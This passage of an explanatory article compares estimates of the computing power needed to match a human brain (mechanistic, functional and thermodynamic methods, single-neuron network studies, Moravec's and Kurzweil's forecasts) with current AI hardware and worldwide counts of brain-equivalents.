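With his other cases included, the range runs from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. For the highest estimate, he multiplies the computation the program needs by 1,000, a number he says he pulled "out of thin air".

The share of the visual cortex that classifies images may not be a meaningful quantity. In mice, the neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements, so there may be no separate part that classifies images. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimates also depend on the choice of program. A network that locates several objects in a picture uses about 300 times as much arithmetic as EfficientNet-B2, and substituting it would raise the estimates by the same factor unless one also assumed that it does a larger share of the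 brain's work.

Eric Drexler applied the same approach to other tasks. A speech-recognition system with roughly human accuracy needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s. He assumed that recognising speech occupies at least 0.1 percent of the brain, which implies no more than 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. His similar estimate from machine translation is 10¹³ FLOP/s. These low estimates depend on the assumed shares of the brain as much as the estimates from vision do.

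For these reasons, Carlsmith trusts the functional method less than the mechanistic one. He treats the estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

### A ceiling from physics

A third approach uses the brain's energy supply to limit how much computing it could do. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of energy as heat:

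E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so the brain's 20 watts could pay for at most:

20 J/s ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹ J/bit) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

*Does a label survive the loop?* (Kopel, 2026), a preprint about consciousness, gives the same figures, and Carlsmith rounds the result to 7 × 10²¹. An earlier estimate by Anders Sandberg in 2016 was more than twice as high, at 1.6 × 10²². He used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for the minimum energy, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature.

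Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. If a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result, it has turned 16 bits into 8, and nobody can recover the original numbers from their sum. At 8 erased bits per operation, an ideal 20-watt computer could perform:

6.7 × 10²¹ bits/s ÷ 8 bits/FLOP ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Carlsmith rounds this to 10²¹. Current multiplier circuits erase many more bits as they compute, which would lower the limit to about 10¹⁹ even if every erasure used the minimum energy.

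This calculation gives an upper limit on what an ordinary computer could do with 20 watts. The brain may not work by erasing bits the way an ordinary computer does, so the calculation limits the arithmetic needed to match a brain only if one assumes that this takes no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases.

Factoring large numbers shows why this assumption could fail. A pair of primes and their product determine each other, so converting one into the other need not erase any information. Yet factoring one number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of about 900 years of processing on a single 2.1 GHz core. In principle, a machine can carry out long computations while erasing very little, and Michael Frank told Carlsmith that some processes in the brain might come close to this.

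Most of the experts whose views Carlsmith reports thought that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOP a computer would need to match it. He finds their arguments persuasive, especially those about the physical nature of the brain's hardware, but notes that these arguments don't depend much on Landauer's principle. He defers to the experts on the upper limit but says the method is not conclusive.

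The ceiling is probably very loose in any case. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, which overlaps with the mechanistic range, although bits and FLOPs measure different things. Kopel also concludes that the limit "decides nothing" at the speeds at which neurons work, because the brain's energy supply would allow 10⁵ to 10⁶ erasures per synapse in 25 milliseconds.

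### What is enough and what is necessary

The next table lists the whole-brain figures from these methods. It also includes AI Impacts' conversion of its TEPS estimate, which assumes that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a few computers it examined.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s, or calculations per second |
| --- | --- |
| Synapses, firing and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
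| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Networks that predict the retina's spikes, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image classifier, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Traversed edges per second, converted | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit arithmetic | at most 10²¹ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, which could be very hard to create. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at below 10 percent. These probabilities express his own confidence, and he says that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

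"More likely than not" allows almost a 50 percent chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too little. People who quote 10¹⁵ as the brain's computing power omit both this uncertainty and the condition about software. They also treat an estimate of how much computation would be enough as a description of what the brain does.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explains the difference with a bridge analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge you know is made of steel. By studying it, you might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build one that does the same job. That isn't necessarily the minimum, because a cleverer design might need far fewer. It also isn't the number of bricks in the steel bridge, which contains none.

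The brain can use far more resources on a task than a computer needs. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally uses an enormous number of spikes, while a computer needs only one operation. But the brain didn't evolve to multiply large numbers, and it may be much more efficient at recognising a predator. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, the amount of computation in the brain would be a better guide to the minimum a computer needs than the bridge analogy suggests.

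The number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain depends on what the machine must have in common with the brain. A machine that only has to match the brain's performance could use any method. If people have to be able to find its software through training or engineering, it may need more computing power than the most efficient program possible. It may need still more if it has to work the way a brain does, and how much more depends on how close the resemblance has to be.

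### Emulation at different levels of detail

Whole-brain emulation means simulating a brain closely enough that the simulation behaves like the original. In a 2008 study, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures:

| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
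| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The small molecules involved in cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The figures differ by a factor of 10²⁸ across the rows, even though all of them describe the same brain. The estimates are also rough. Carlsmith points out that applying the study's usual method to the row with individual neurons and spikes would mean multiplying 10¹⁵ elements by 10 FLOP and 1,000 time steps per second. That gives 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, ten times the published number.

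Even the published 10¹⁸ is above Carlsmith's own range for a brain whose neurons also send individual spikes. This is mainly because the emulation estimate counts operations for every element at every time step, while he counts them for synapses only when a spike arrives. Estimates by Henry Markram, who led a large project to simulate the brain, show the effect of detail even more clearly. In 2012 he estimated that a very detailed simulation would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and in 2018 that a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules would need about 4 × 10²⁹.

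Nobody knows which level of detail would be enough to emulate a brain. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, the consensus fell somewhere between individual spikes and cell chemistry, which corresponds to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The participants had chosen to attend the workshop, so they were not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is an obvious test case for simulating a nervous system because it has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. By the time of Carlsmith's report, they still hadn't built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Running a Hodgkin–Huxley model of all 302 neurons would take only about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, far less than a single V100 GPU can perform, so a lack of computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

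## How much computation one neuron does

Most estimates of the brain's operations per second treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. If real neurons do much more than that, the estimates could be too low.

The main reason to suspect that a neuron does more than add up its inputs is its dendrites, the branching fibres where it receives most of them. The combined effect of active synapses depends on where they are on the dendrites, which wouldn't matter if the neuron were a simple adder. Many synapses have NMDA receptors, which let more current through when the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of such a synapse depends on whether its neighbours are active or were a little earlier, because the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, they can set off an NMDA spike, a surge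 of voltage in that part of the dendrite.

### A network that imitates a rat neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial neural network had to be to imitate it. The neuron was a computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation splits the cell into many small compartments and solves thousands of equations for the currents in them.

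The researchers sent random spikes to the simulated synapses and recorded when the simulated cell fired. They then trained networks to predict, from the same input, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. They first tested this method on a simpler simulated neuron, which adds up input from 100 synapses and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. The detailed cell was much harder to predict, and they got a good fit only with a network of seven layers, each with 128 units that read a stretch of recent activity. The version of the paper published in *Neuron* in 2021 gives five to eight layers.

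When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the neuron's output just as well. The neuron still had its branching shape and its other voltage-dependent currents, so those features alone don't require a deep network. NMDA receptors on a single branch don't require one either, since four hidden units were enough in a separate test on one nine-synapse branch of a simulated mouse neuron. The need for depth seems to come from combining many branches that have these receptors.

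The measure of accuracy was the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the network assigns a higher chance of a spike to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to a randomly chosen one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.991.

### Comparing human and rat neurons

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint that the journal *PNAS* published under a new title in July 2026, kept the network the same and changed the neuron. They trained a three-layer network on each of 24 simulated cells and scored each cell by how badly the network reproduced it. They call the score the Functional Complexity Index (FCI):

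FCI = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1.

Twelve of the cells were human and twelve were from rats, with three per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 of the cortex. The human cells scored 0.38 on average and the rat cells 0.22. The groups didn't overlap, as the lowest human cell scored 0.31 and the highest rat cell 0.25, according to the individual scores in *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face, where the researchers released their trained networks.

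Because the index is logarithmic, the gap is easier to see as a count of errors. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. Each simulated cell fired about once a second, so there were about 999 milliseconds without a spike for every one with a spike. For a typical human cell, the network gave about six of those 999 milliseconds a higher spike probability than the one that contained the spike. For a typical rat cell, the number was about three.

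Part of the difference comes from the size and shape of the dendrites. According to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a human layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron total about 11.6 millimetres in length, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Among the 24 cells, total dendritic surface area accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the index. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 percent. The number of such branches accounted for only 29 percent by itself.

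Aizenbud and colleagues also report that 23 features explain the index completely. Almost any 23 features would, because a linear formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can fit 24 numbers exactly. Their best set of four features accounts for 88 percent, but this result also warrants caution because they picked the set from 58 candidates using only 24 cells.

The rest of the difference comes from the synapses. When every cell had rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by less. In the simulations, human synapses let more current through and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Giving rat synapses only one of these properties barely raised the index, while giving them both raised it substantially. On one branch of a simulated human neuron, the response began to rise steeply once about 35 human synapses were active together, but it did not do so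 with 50 rat synapses.

The evidence for the synaptic part is less secure. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) compared human and rodent neurons and found that human neurons were less able to generate NMDA spikes, apparently because their dendrites are wider. An earlier study, *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, had proposed a different index, the number of NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without them affecting one another. Human cells scored higher on that too, but Aizenbud and colleagues took their settings for human synapses from that study, so the two results aren't independent.

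The simulations could also understate the complexity of human neurons. They left out the dendrites' own voltage-dependent sodium and calcium channels, because few models of them have been checked against experiments. Neuroscience News' *Newly identified dendritic action potentials give humans unique brain power* describes a previously unseen type of electrical spike in human dendrites. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* suggests that frequent narrow points in human dendrites divide them into more compartments that can respond separately.

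### Is one neuron a deep network?

In the Hebrew University's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, Steigman (2026) made the much stronger claim that a human cortical neuron has computational capabilities "equivalent to those of a deep neural network". According to SciTechDaily's *A Single Human Neuron Is Far More Powerful Than Scientists Thought*, one cell's computations could "rival the work of" such a network.

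The comparison with a deep network comes from the earlier study, which simulated a rat neuron, so it doesn't set human neurons apart from those of rats. The press release also says that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", but rats were the only other mammal studied.

SciTechDaily also reports that human neurons needed more complex networks to imitate them. The index doesn't measure this, since every cell got the same three-layer network. That network scored above 0.99 on all 24 cells, about as well as the seven-layer network did on the earlier rat neuron. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier simulation included active channels in the dendrites, but they show that the number of layers needed depends on the simulation and the accuracy required. By contrast, Aizenbud and colleagues found that the ranking of the cells stayed almost the same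 with shallower or deeper networks, and *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* shows that networks fit a human neuron less well than a rat neuron at every depth tried.

The larger problem is that reproducing everything a neuron does shows only that a network can do at least as much as the neuron. The network may also be able to do things the neuron can't, just as a desktop computer that imitates a pocket calculator can also run a web browser.

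A seven-layer network can learn to recognise handwritten digits if training adjusts all its layers. According to Beniaguev and colleagues, only the synapses of a neuron can learn, and these correspond to the network's input layer. The other layers represent the fixed way the cell combines its inputs. The team suggests trying to teach a neuron to classify digits in a future experiment. The press release gives distinguishing cats from dogs as an example of what a neuron could do, but both studies used random spikes as input and neither tested whether a neuron can recognise anything.

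ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre where the researchers work, gives a more careful account. It says that simulating one cortical neuron takes around 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons, which matches five to seven layers of 128 neurons each. It leaves open which of the neuron's capabilities the brain uses.

### Multiplying by every neuron

After the 2021 paper appeared, St Jules (2021) concluded in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* that comparisons with artificial networks probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains. The size of the underestimate depends on how much arithmetic the artificial network does to imitate a neuron.

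Carlsmith estimates that deep networks trained to imitate neurons use about 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, compared with 5,000 to 13,000 for models close to the simple adder. With the top figure and a round 10¹¹ neurons, the total is:

10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10¹¹ neurons = 10²¹ FLOP/s

The networks released in 2026 give a similar figure. Each takes up 59 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so it has about 15 million weights. If it multiplies and adds with every weight once per millisecond, one neuron costs:

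1.5 × 10⁷ weights × 2 FLOP × 1,000 per second = 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

A total of 10²¹ FLOP/s is 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Part of this gap comes from counting neurons in the cerebellum, which neither study modelled. They make up 80 percent of the brain's neurons, and leaving them out reduces the total to about 2 × 10²⁰.

Much of the arithmetic is also multiplication by zero. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which takes input from every synapse, while each later layer takes input from only 128 units. The first layer's inputs are zero wherever no spike has arrived, so a program could skip them, as Carlsmith does in his count. At one spike per second per synapse, this would reduce the first layer's computation about a thousandfold, but the program would still have to compute the later layers every millisecond.

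The network may also be larger than necessary. Beniaguev and colleagues call its size an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because their training may have failed to find a much smaller network that works as well. They tried only two types of network and weren't looking for the one that needed the least computation. Even so, the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it copied.

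Carlsmith has more basic doubts about using such networks to estimate how much computation the brain needs. Nobody knows how accurate the detailed simulations are. Erik De Schutter told him there is no reliable way to measure how a real neuron responds to a particular pattern of input across its dendrites. A network that copies a simulation perfectly also copies its mistakes and any details that don't affect what the brain does.

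It is also unclear whether every spike has to come at the right millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that the firing rate is enough in many contexts, though not all. One reason is that the brain keeps working despite noise that shifts the timing of its spikes. If he is right, a network that predicts spikes to the millisecond is solving a harder problem than necessary.

Much simpler models can be surprisingly accurate. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study in which Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues also tried to predict the behaviour of a detailed simulated neuron, but with input patterns like those in a living brain instead of random ones. A model that added up the inputs and applied one nonlinear function to the total predicted the cell's voltage with over 90 percent accuracy. This is probably the best evidence that a neuron's useful work takes less computation than the seven-layer network suggests, but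 it isn't decisive, because the study covered only voltage below the threshold for firing.

A model that predicts a neuron's output accurately might still leave out the part that matters. As Carlsmith points out, someone could predict a lot about a conversation from its volume and the timing of turns without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. Researchers usually don't know what a given neuron contributes to a task, so they can't check whether a model leaves it out.

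### How many neurons would imitate one multiplier?

The same test can be run in reverse, by estimating how many neurons it would take to imitate one arithmetic unit on a chip. The rough calculation below uses idealised neurons that add their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold.

Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers mostly means multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers. Long multiplication pairs every digit of one with every digit of the other. One neuron can handle each pair by firing only if both digits are 1, which takes 24 × 24 = 576 neurons. Adding up the resulting 24 rows takes 23 × 24 = 552 one-digit additions with carrying. Each addition needs two neurons. The first produces the carry and fires if at least two of its three inputs are active. The second produces the digit by subtracting twice the carry from the number of active inputs and firing if anything is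 left:

576 + 2 × 552 = 1,680 neurons

This count leaves out the neurons needed to handle exponents, round results and synchronize signals, though a more efficient circuit might use fewer neurons for the rest.

Speed makes a much bigger difference. A chip's multiplier can produce about 10⁹ results per second. If the neurons took one step per millisecond, which is far faster than most neurons fire, their circuit could produce at most 1,000 per second. Matching the chip's multiplier would take a million copies of the circuit, or about 1.7 billion neurons. By this test, a whole brain's 86 billion neurons would match about 50 multipliers, or 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

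Using artificial networks to imitate neurons gave 10²¹ FLOP/s for the same brain, 20 billion times the estimate based on neurons doing arithmetic. Both estimates reflect the inefficiency of making one kind of machine do a task that suits the other. A chip has to calculate the currents that flow naturally through a dendrite, and neurons have to do exact arithmetic one digit at a time.

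## When AI hardware reaches the brain estimates

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of when computers would match the brain's operations per second. Their dates depended on their estimates for the brain, the price of the machine and how quickly they expected computing to get cheaper. Most of those dates have now passed.

### Moravec's forecasts

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's processing speed twice. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1970s he counted the brain's switching operations and got about 10¹² per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³ per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, though in 2004 he remembered the personal computer's price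 as $10,000.

The supercomputer forecast came true early. In 2004, a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech built for about $6 million exceeded 10¹³ operations per second on a benchmark.

By 1998, Moravec was scaling by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that the largest supercomputers would exceed that within a decade, and IBM's BlueGene/L did so in 2005. He cared more about when a $1,000 machine would reach that speed, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when it could run scientific simulations.

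He supported the new figure with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov applied a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The support is weak because nobody had measured that share. If it were a third, the same reasoning would put the brain's figure ten times lower.

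The $1,000 forecasts are harder to check. Grace (2015) found that a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, within a factor of three of Moravec's trend line. For 2025, Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, puts spending on leading AI hardware at about $100 billion and the year's supply at about 10²² FLOP/s:

10²² FLOP/s ÷ $10¹¹ × $1,000 = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

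On this rough calculation, Moravec's 1998 forecast was right, though he later became more cautious. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, he thought in 2009 that it would take another 20 to 30 years. The calculation favors his 1998 forecast because it uses peak speeds and because $1,000 buys only a twentieth of a chip that costs about $20,000, rather than a complete computer.

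### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he gave 2020 in one passage and 2023 in another, and expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010.

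Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* lowered his estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, for programs that do the same job as each region of the brain. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives 10¹⁹ for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. The appendix again gives 2023 as the year a $1,000 machine would match the brain, while a timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives 2020.

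Supercomputers reached the forecast level about three years late, when China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2013. The $1,000 forecast was much further off, since $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of the lower brain figure in 2025. Kurzweil had assumed that computing on hardware specialised for neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper, so it seems fair to count the fast, low-precision arithmetic of AI chips. Counting it raises the 2025 figure to about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per $1,000, still less than a tenth of 10¹⁶.

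Kurzweil was wrong mainly about the rate of improvement. He thought computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that this growth would speed up. Shiller, citing the research group Epoch, puts the increase for AI chips at about 30 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Kurzweil also argued that even a large error in his brain estimate would shift his dates by only a few years. If performance doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 years, but at 30 percent a year it shifts the date by almost nine.

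| Forecast | Brain figure | Machine and date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million, before 2010 | reached in 2004 for $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000, by 2030 | reached by 2025 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | largest supercomputers, by about 2008 | reached in 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000, in the 2020s | reached about 2025, at peak speed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | supercomputers, by 2010 | reached in 2013 |
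| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000, 2020 or 2023 | 25 to 200 times short in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000, 2023 | 12 to 100 times short in 2025 |

If the computing power that $1,000 buys grows by 30 percent a year, it would reach 10¹⁶ FLOP/s between about 2034 and 2043, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that the 2005 book also forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in the early 2030s, which now looks very unlikely.

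### How fast current machines are

Chips run faster on less precise numbers. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits per number, while AI models can often work with 16, 8 or even 4.

It also matters whether the figure is a peak or a sustained rate. A peak assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. Chip makers often quote "sparse" peaks, which also assume that half of a model's weights are zeros the chip can skip. Without that assumption, the peak is half as high. A sustained rate is what a machine achieves when running a task, so it varies with the task.

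The next table compares several machines with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the amount that Carlsmith considers more likely than not enough to match a brain.

| Machine | Number format and type of rate | FLOP/s | Multiple of 10¹⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 64-bit, peak | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.04 |
| One NVIDIA B200 | 16-bit, peak | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 |
| One NVIDIA B200 | 4-bit, peak | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 18 |
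| One NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 4-bit, peak | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 |
| LineShine supercomputer (2026) | 64-bit, sustained | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2,200 |
| AI data centre using 1.2 gigawatts | 16-bit or lower, sustained (estimate) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 million |

The B200 figures come from Shiller and the Rubin figure from Sharma. The B200's speed varies by a factor of 450 depending on the number format. With 64-bit numbers, its speed is just above the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and with 4-bit numbers it is within a factor of six of the top.

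A supercomputer's sustained speed can depend heavily on the benchmark. LineShine, in Shenzhen, led the June 2026 edition of the twice-yearly supercomputer ranking TOP500 (2026). It sustained about 80 percent of its peak speed, but on a benchmark that suits such machines well. The previous leader, El Capitan in California, sustained 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on that benchmark and only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ on another that spends more of its time moving data, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). The two rates differ by a factor of about 100, though both are for 64-bit numbers.

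The data-centre figure is an estimate for a site on the scale of the largest ones. Sharma assumes that AI hardware performs about 10¹² FLOP per joule in practice, after losses from cooling, waiting for data and idle units:

1.2 × 10⁹ J/s × 10¹² FLOP/J = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The B200's peak is 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit arithmetic, which Carlsmith thinks is precise enough. That is nine times his central estimate for the brain. But the chip uses about 1,000 watts, so at Sharma's practical efficiency it would perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, equal to that estimate. Comparing the brain estimate with the peak on the specification sheet therefore overstates the chip's relative performance about ninefold.

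### Choosing what to compare with one brain

People usually interact with one running copy of a model rather than with a chip or a data centre. To write a token, a standard language model uses roughly 2 FLOP per parameter. Llama-3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, would therefore need the following to write 100 tokens a second:

2 FLOP × 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters × 100 tokens/s = 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

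Shiller uses the same formula but reports 8 × 10¹⁴, which is ten times too high. Mixture-of-experts models can need less compute. For example, Qwen3.8 Max uses about 95 billion parameters per token, so a copy generating text at the same speed would perform about 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Each of these copies performs between a fiftieth and a twelfth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A data centre running many of them could still exceed that estimate by a factor of a million, but this compares many copies with one person. It would make more sense to compare 1.2 million people with a data centre that has 1.2 million brain-equivalents of computing power.

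Counting a data centre's chips together is more reasonable when many of them work on one problem, as in training a model, than when they run copies of a model in separate conversations. A single chip isn't a natural unit either. At one byte per parameter, Llama-3 405B takes up 405 gigabytes, about five times the main memory of an NVIDIA H100, so one copy needs several chips, and those chips serve many conversations at once.

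### Counting brain-equivalents worldwide

Two recent papers extend the boundary to the whole world. Sharma starts from electricity. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁰ watts. He divides this by 1.3 to remove cooling and other overheads, assumes that 5 to 30 percent of the rest went to AI, and multiplies by 10¹² FLOP per joule. At the 30 percent end:

4.7 × 10¹⁰ J/s ÷ 1.3 × 0.30 × 10¹² FLOP/J ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s

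At his central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, this equals about 1.1 million brain-equivalents. At the 5 percent end, the total is 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 180,000 brain-equivalents.

Sharma allows the brain figure to range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. He gives the resulting range as 10⁵ to 10⁷ brain-equivalents, but his inputs give 18,000 to 11 million. He puts the midpoint at about a million, but later says the world already has tens of millions, which doesn't fit his calculation. When he combines the main uncertainties, he allows an error of 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 30 to 100) either way.

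Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, counts chips instead. NVIDIA said it had sold 3.5 million of its Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. He guesses that these made up about 60 percent of the world's output of AI computing power and rounds the total to the equivalent of 5 million chips. For 2025, he lists a peak of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s, which excludes chips from earlier years. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is 13 million brain-equivalents.

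The two totals would be closer if they used the same figure for a brain. With 10¹⁵, Sharma's range would have been 1.8 to 11 million. Most of the remaining gap could come from comparing sustained rates in 2024 with peak rates in 2025. But this agreement doesn't show whether 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ is the better figure for a brain.

Shiller mainly wants to estimate how many "digital minds" there could be, meaning AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence. He assumes that between 0.001 and 10 percent of the world's AI computing power will go to them. If each mind requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, his scenarios for 2030 range from 780 to 106 million minds. Most of this spread comes from the assumed share, which varies ten-thousandfold, while his forecasts of total computing power vary only about fourteenfold.

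Even 13 million brain-equivalents is only about one for every 600 people. In Shiller's middle scenario, the world's AI chips reach about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in 2035. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that would be almost one brain-equivalent for each of today's roughly 8 billion people. In his most cautious scenario, the total levels off near 10²³ FLOP/s, or about 100 million brain-equivalents.

### Energy per operation

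The brain is often said to be far more energy-efficient than a computer, but recent estimates disagree about the size of its lead. Olin-Ammentorp counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 7 × 10¹³ operations a second on 20 watts:

7 × 10¹³ operations/s ÷ 20 J/s = 3.5 × 10¹² operations per joule

With 10¹⁵ synapses, the result is 35 trillion operations per joule. He compares this range with a survey of 170 AI chips and systems. Most fall below the range's lower end of 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers come close to it or exceed it.

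Sharma instead divides the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by its 20 watts, which gives 50 to 5,000 trillion FLOP per joule. He uses a figure of 1 trillion FLOP per joule for AI hardware in practice and concludes that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient, although his inputs give 1.7 to 3.7.

| Basis | Trillion operations per joule |
| --- | --- |
| Brain, one operation per spike arriving at a synapse | 3.5 to 35 |
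| Brain, credited with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 50 to 5,000 |
| B200, 4-bit, peak | 18 |
| B200, 8-bit, peak | 9 |
| AI hardware in practice | 1 |
| El Capitan, 64-bit, sustained | 0.06 |

The two papers agree about the brain's power consumption but count different operations. Sharma's range works out to roughly 14 to 140 FLOP for every spike arrival, which Olin-Ammentorp counts as one operation. The range includes arithmetic that a computer might need to imitate processes inside neurons. For the same power consumption, a higher estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match a brain makes the brain look more efficient.

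They also treat the chips differently. Many of the best chip figures are peaks, while Sharma's 1 trillion accounts for everything that slows hardware down. The brain is anywhere from 5,000 times more efficient than AI hardware to about five times less efficient, depending on which rows of the table one picks. The second result overstates the chip's advantage, because a multiplication and an addition count as two FLOP while a spike arrival counts as one operation.

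Olin-Ammentorp also compares energy per word, which avoids counting operations. A person whose brain draws 20 watts and who speaks 200 words a minute uses 6 joules per word. In public benchmarks, 12 language models running on NVIDIA chips generally used less, counting two tokens per word.

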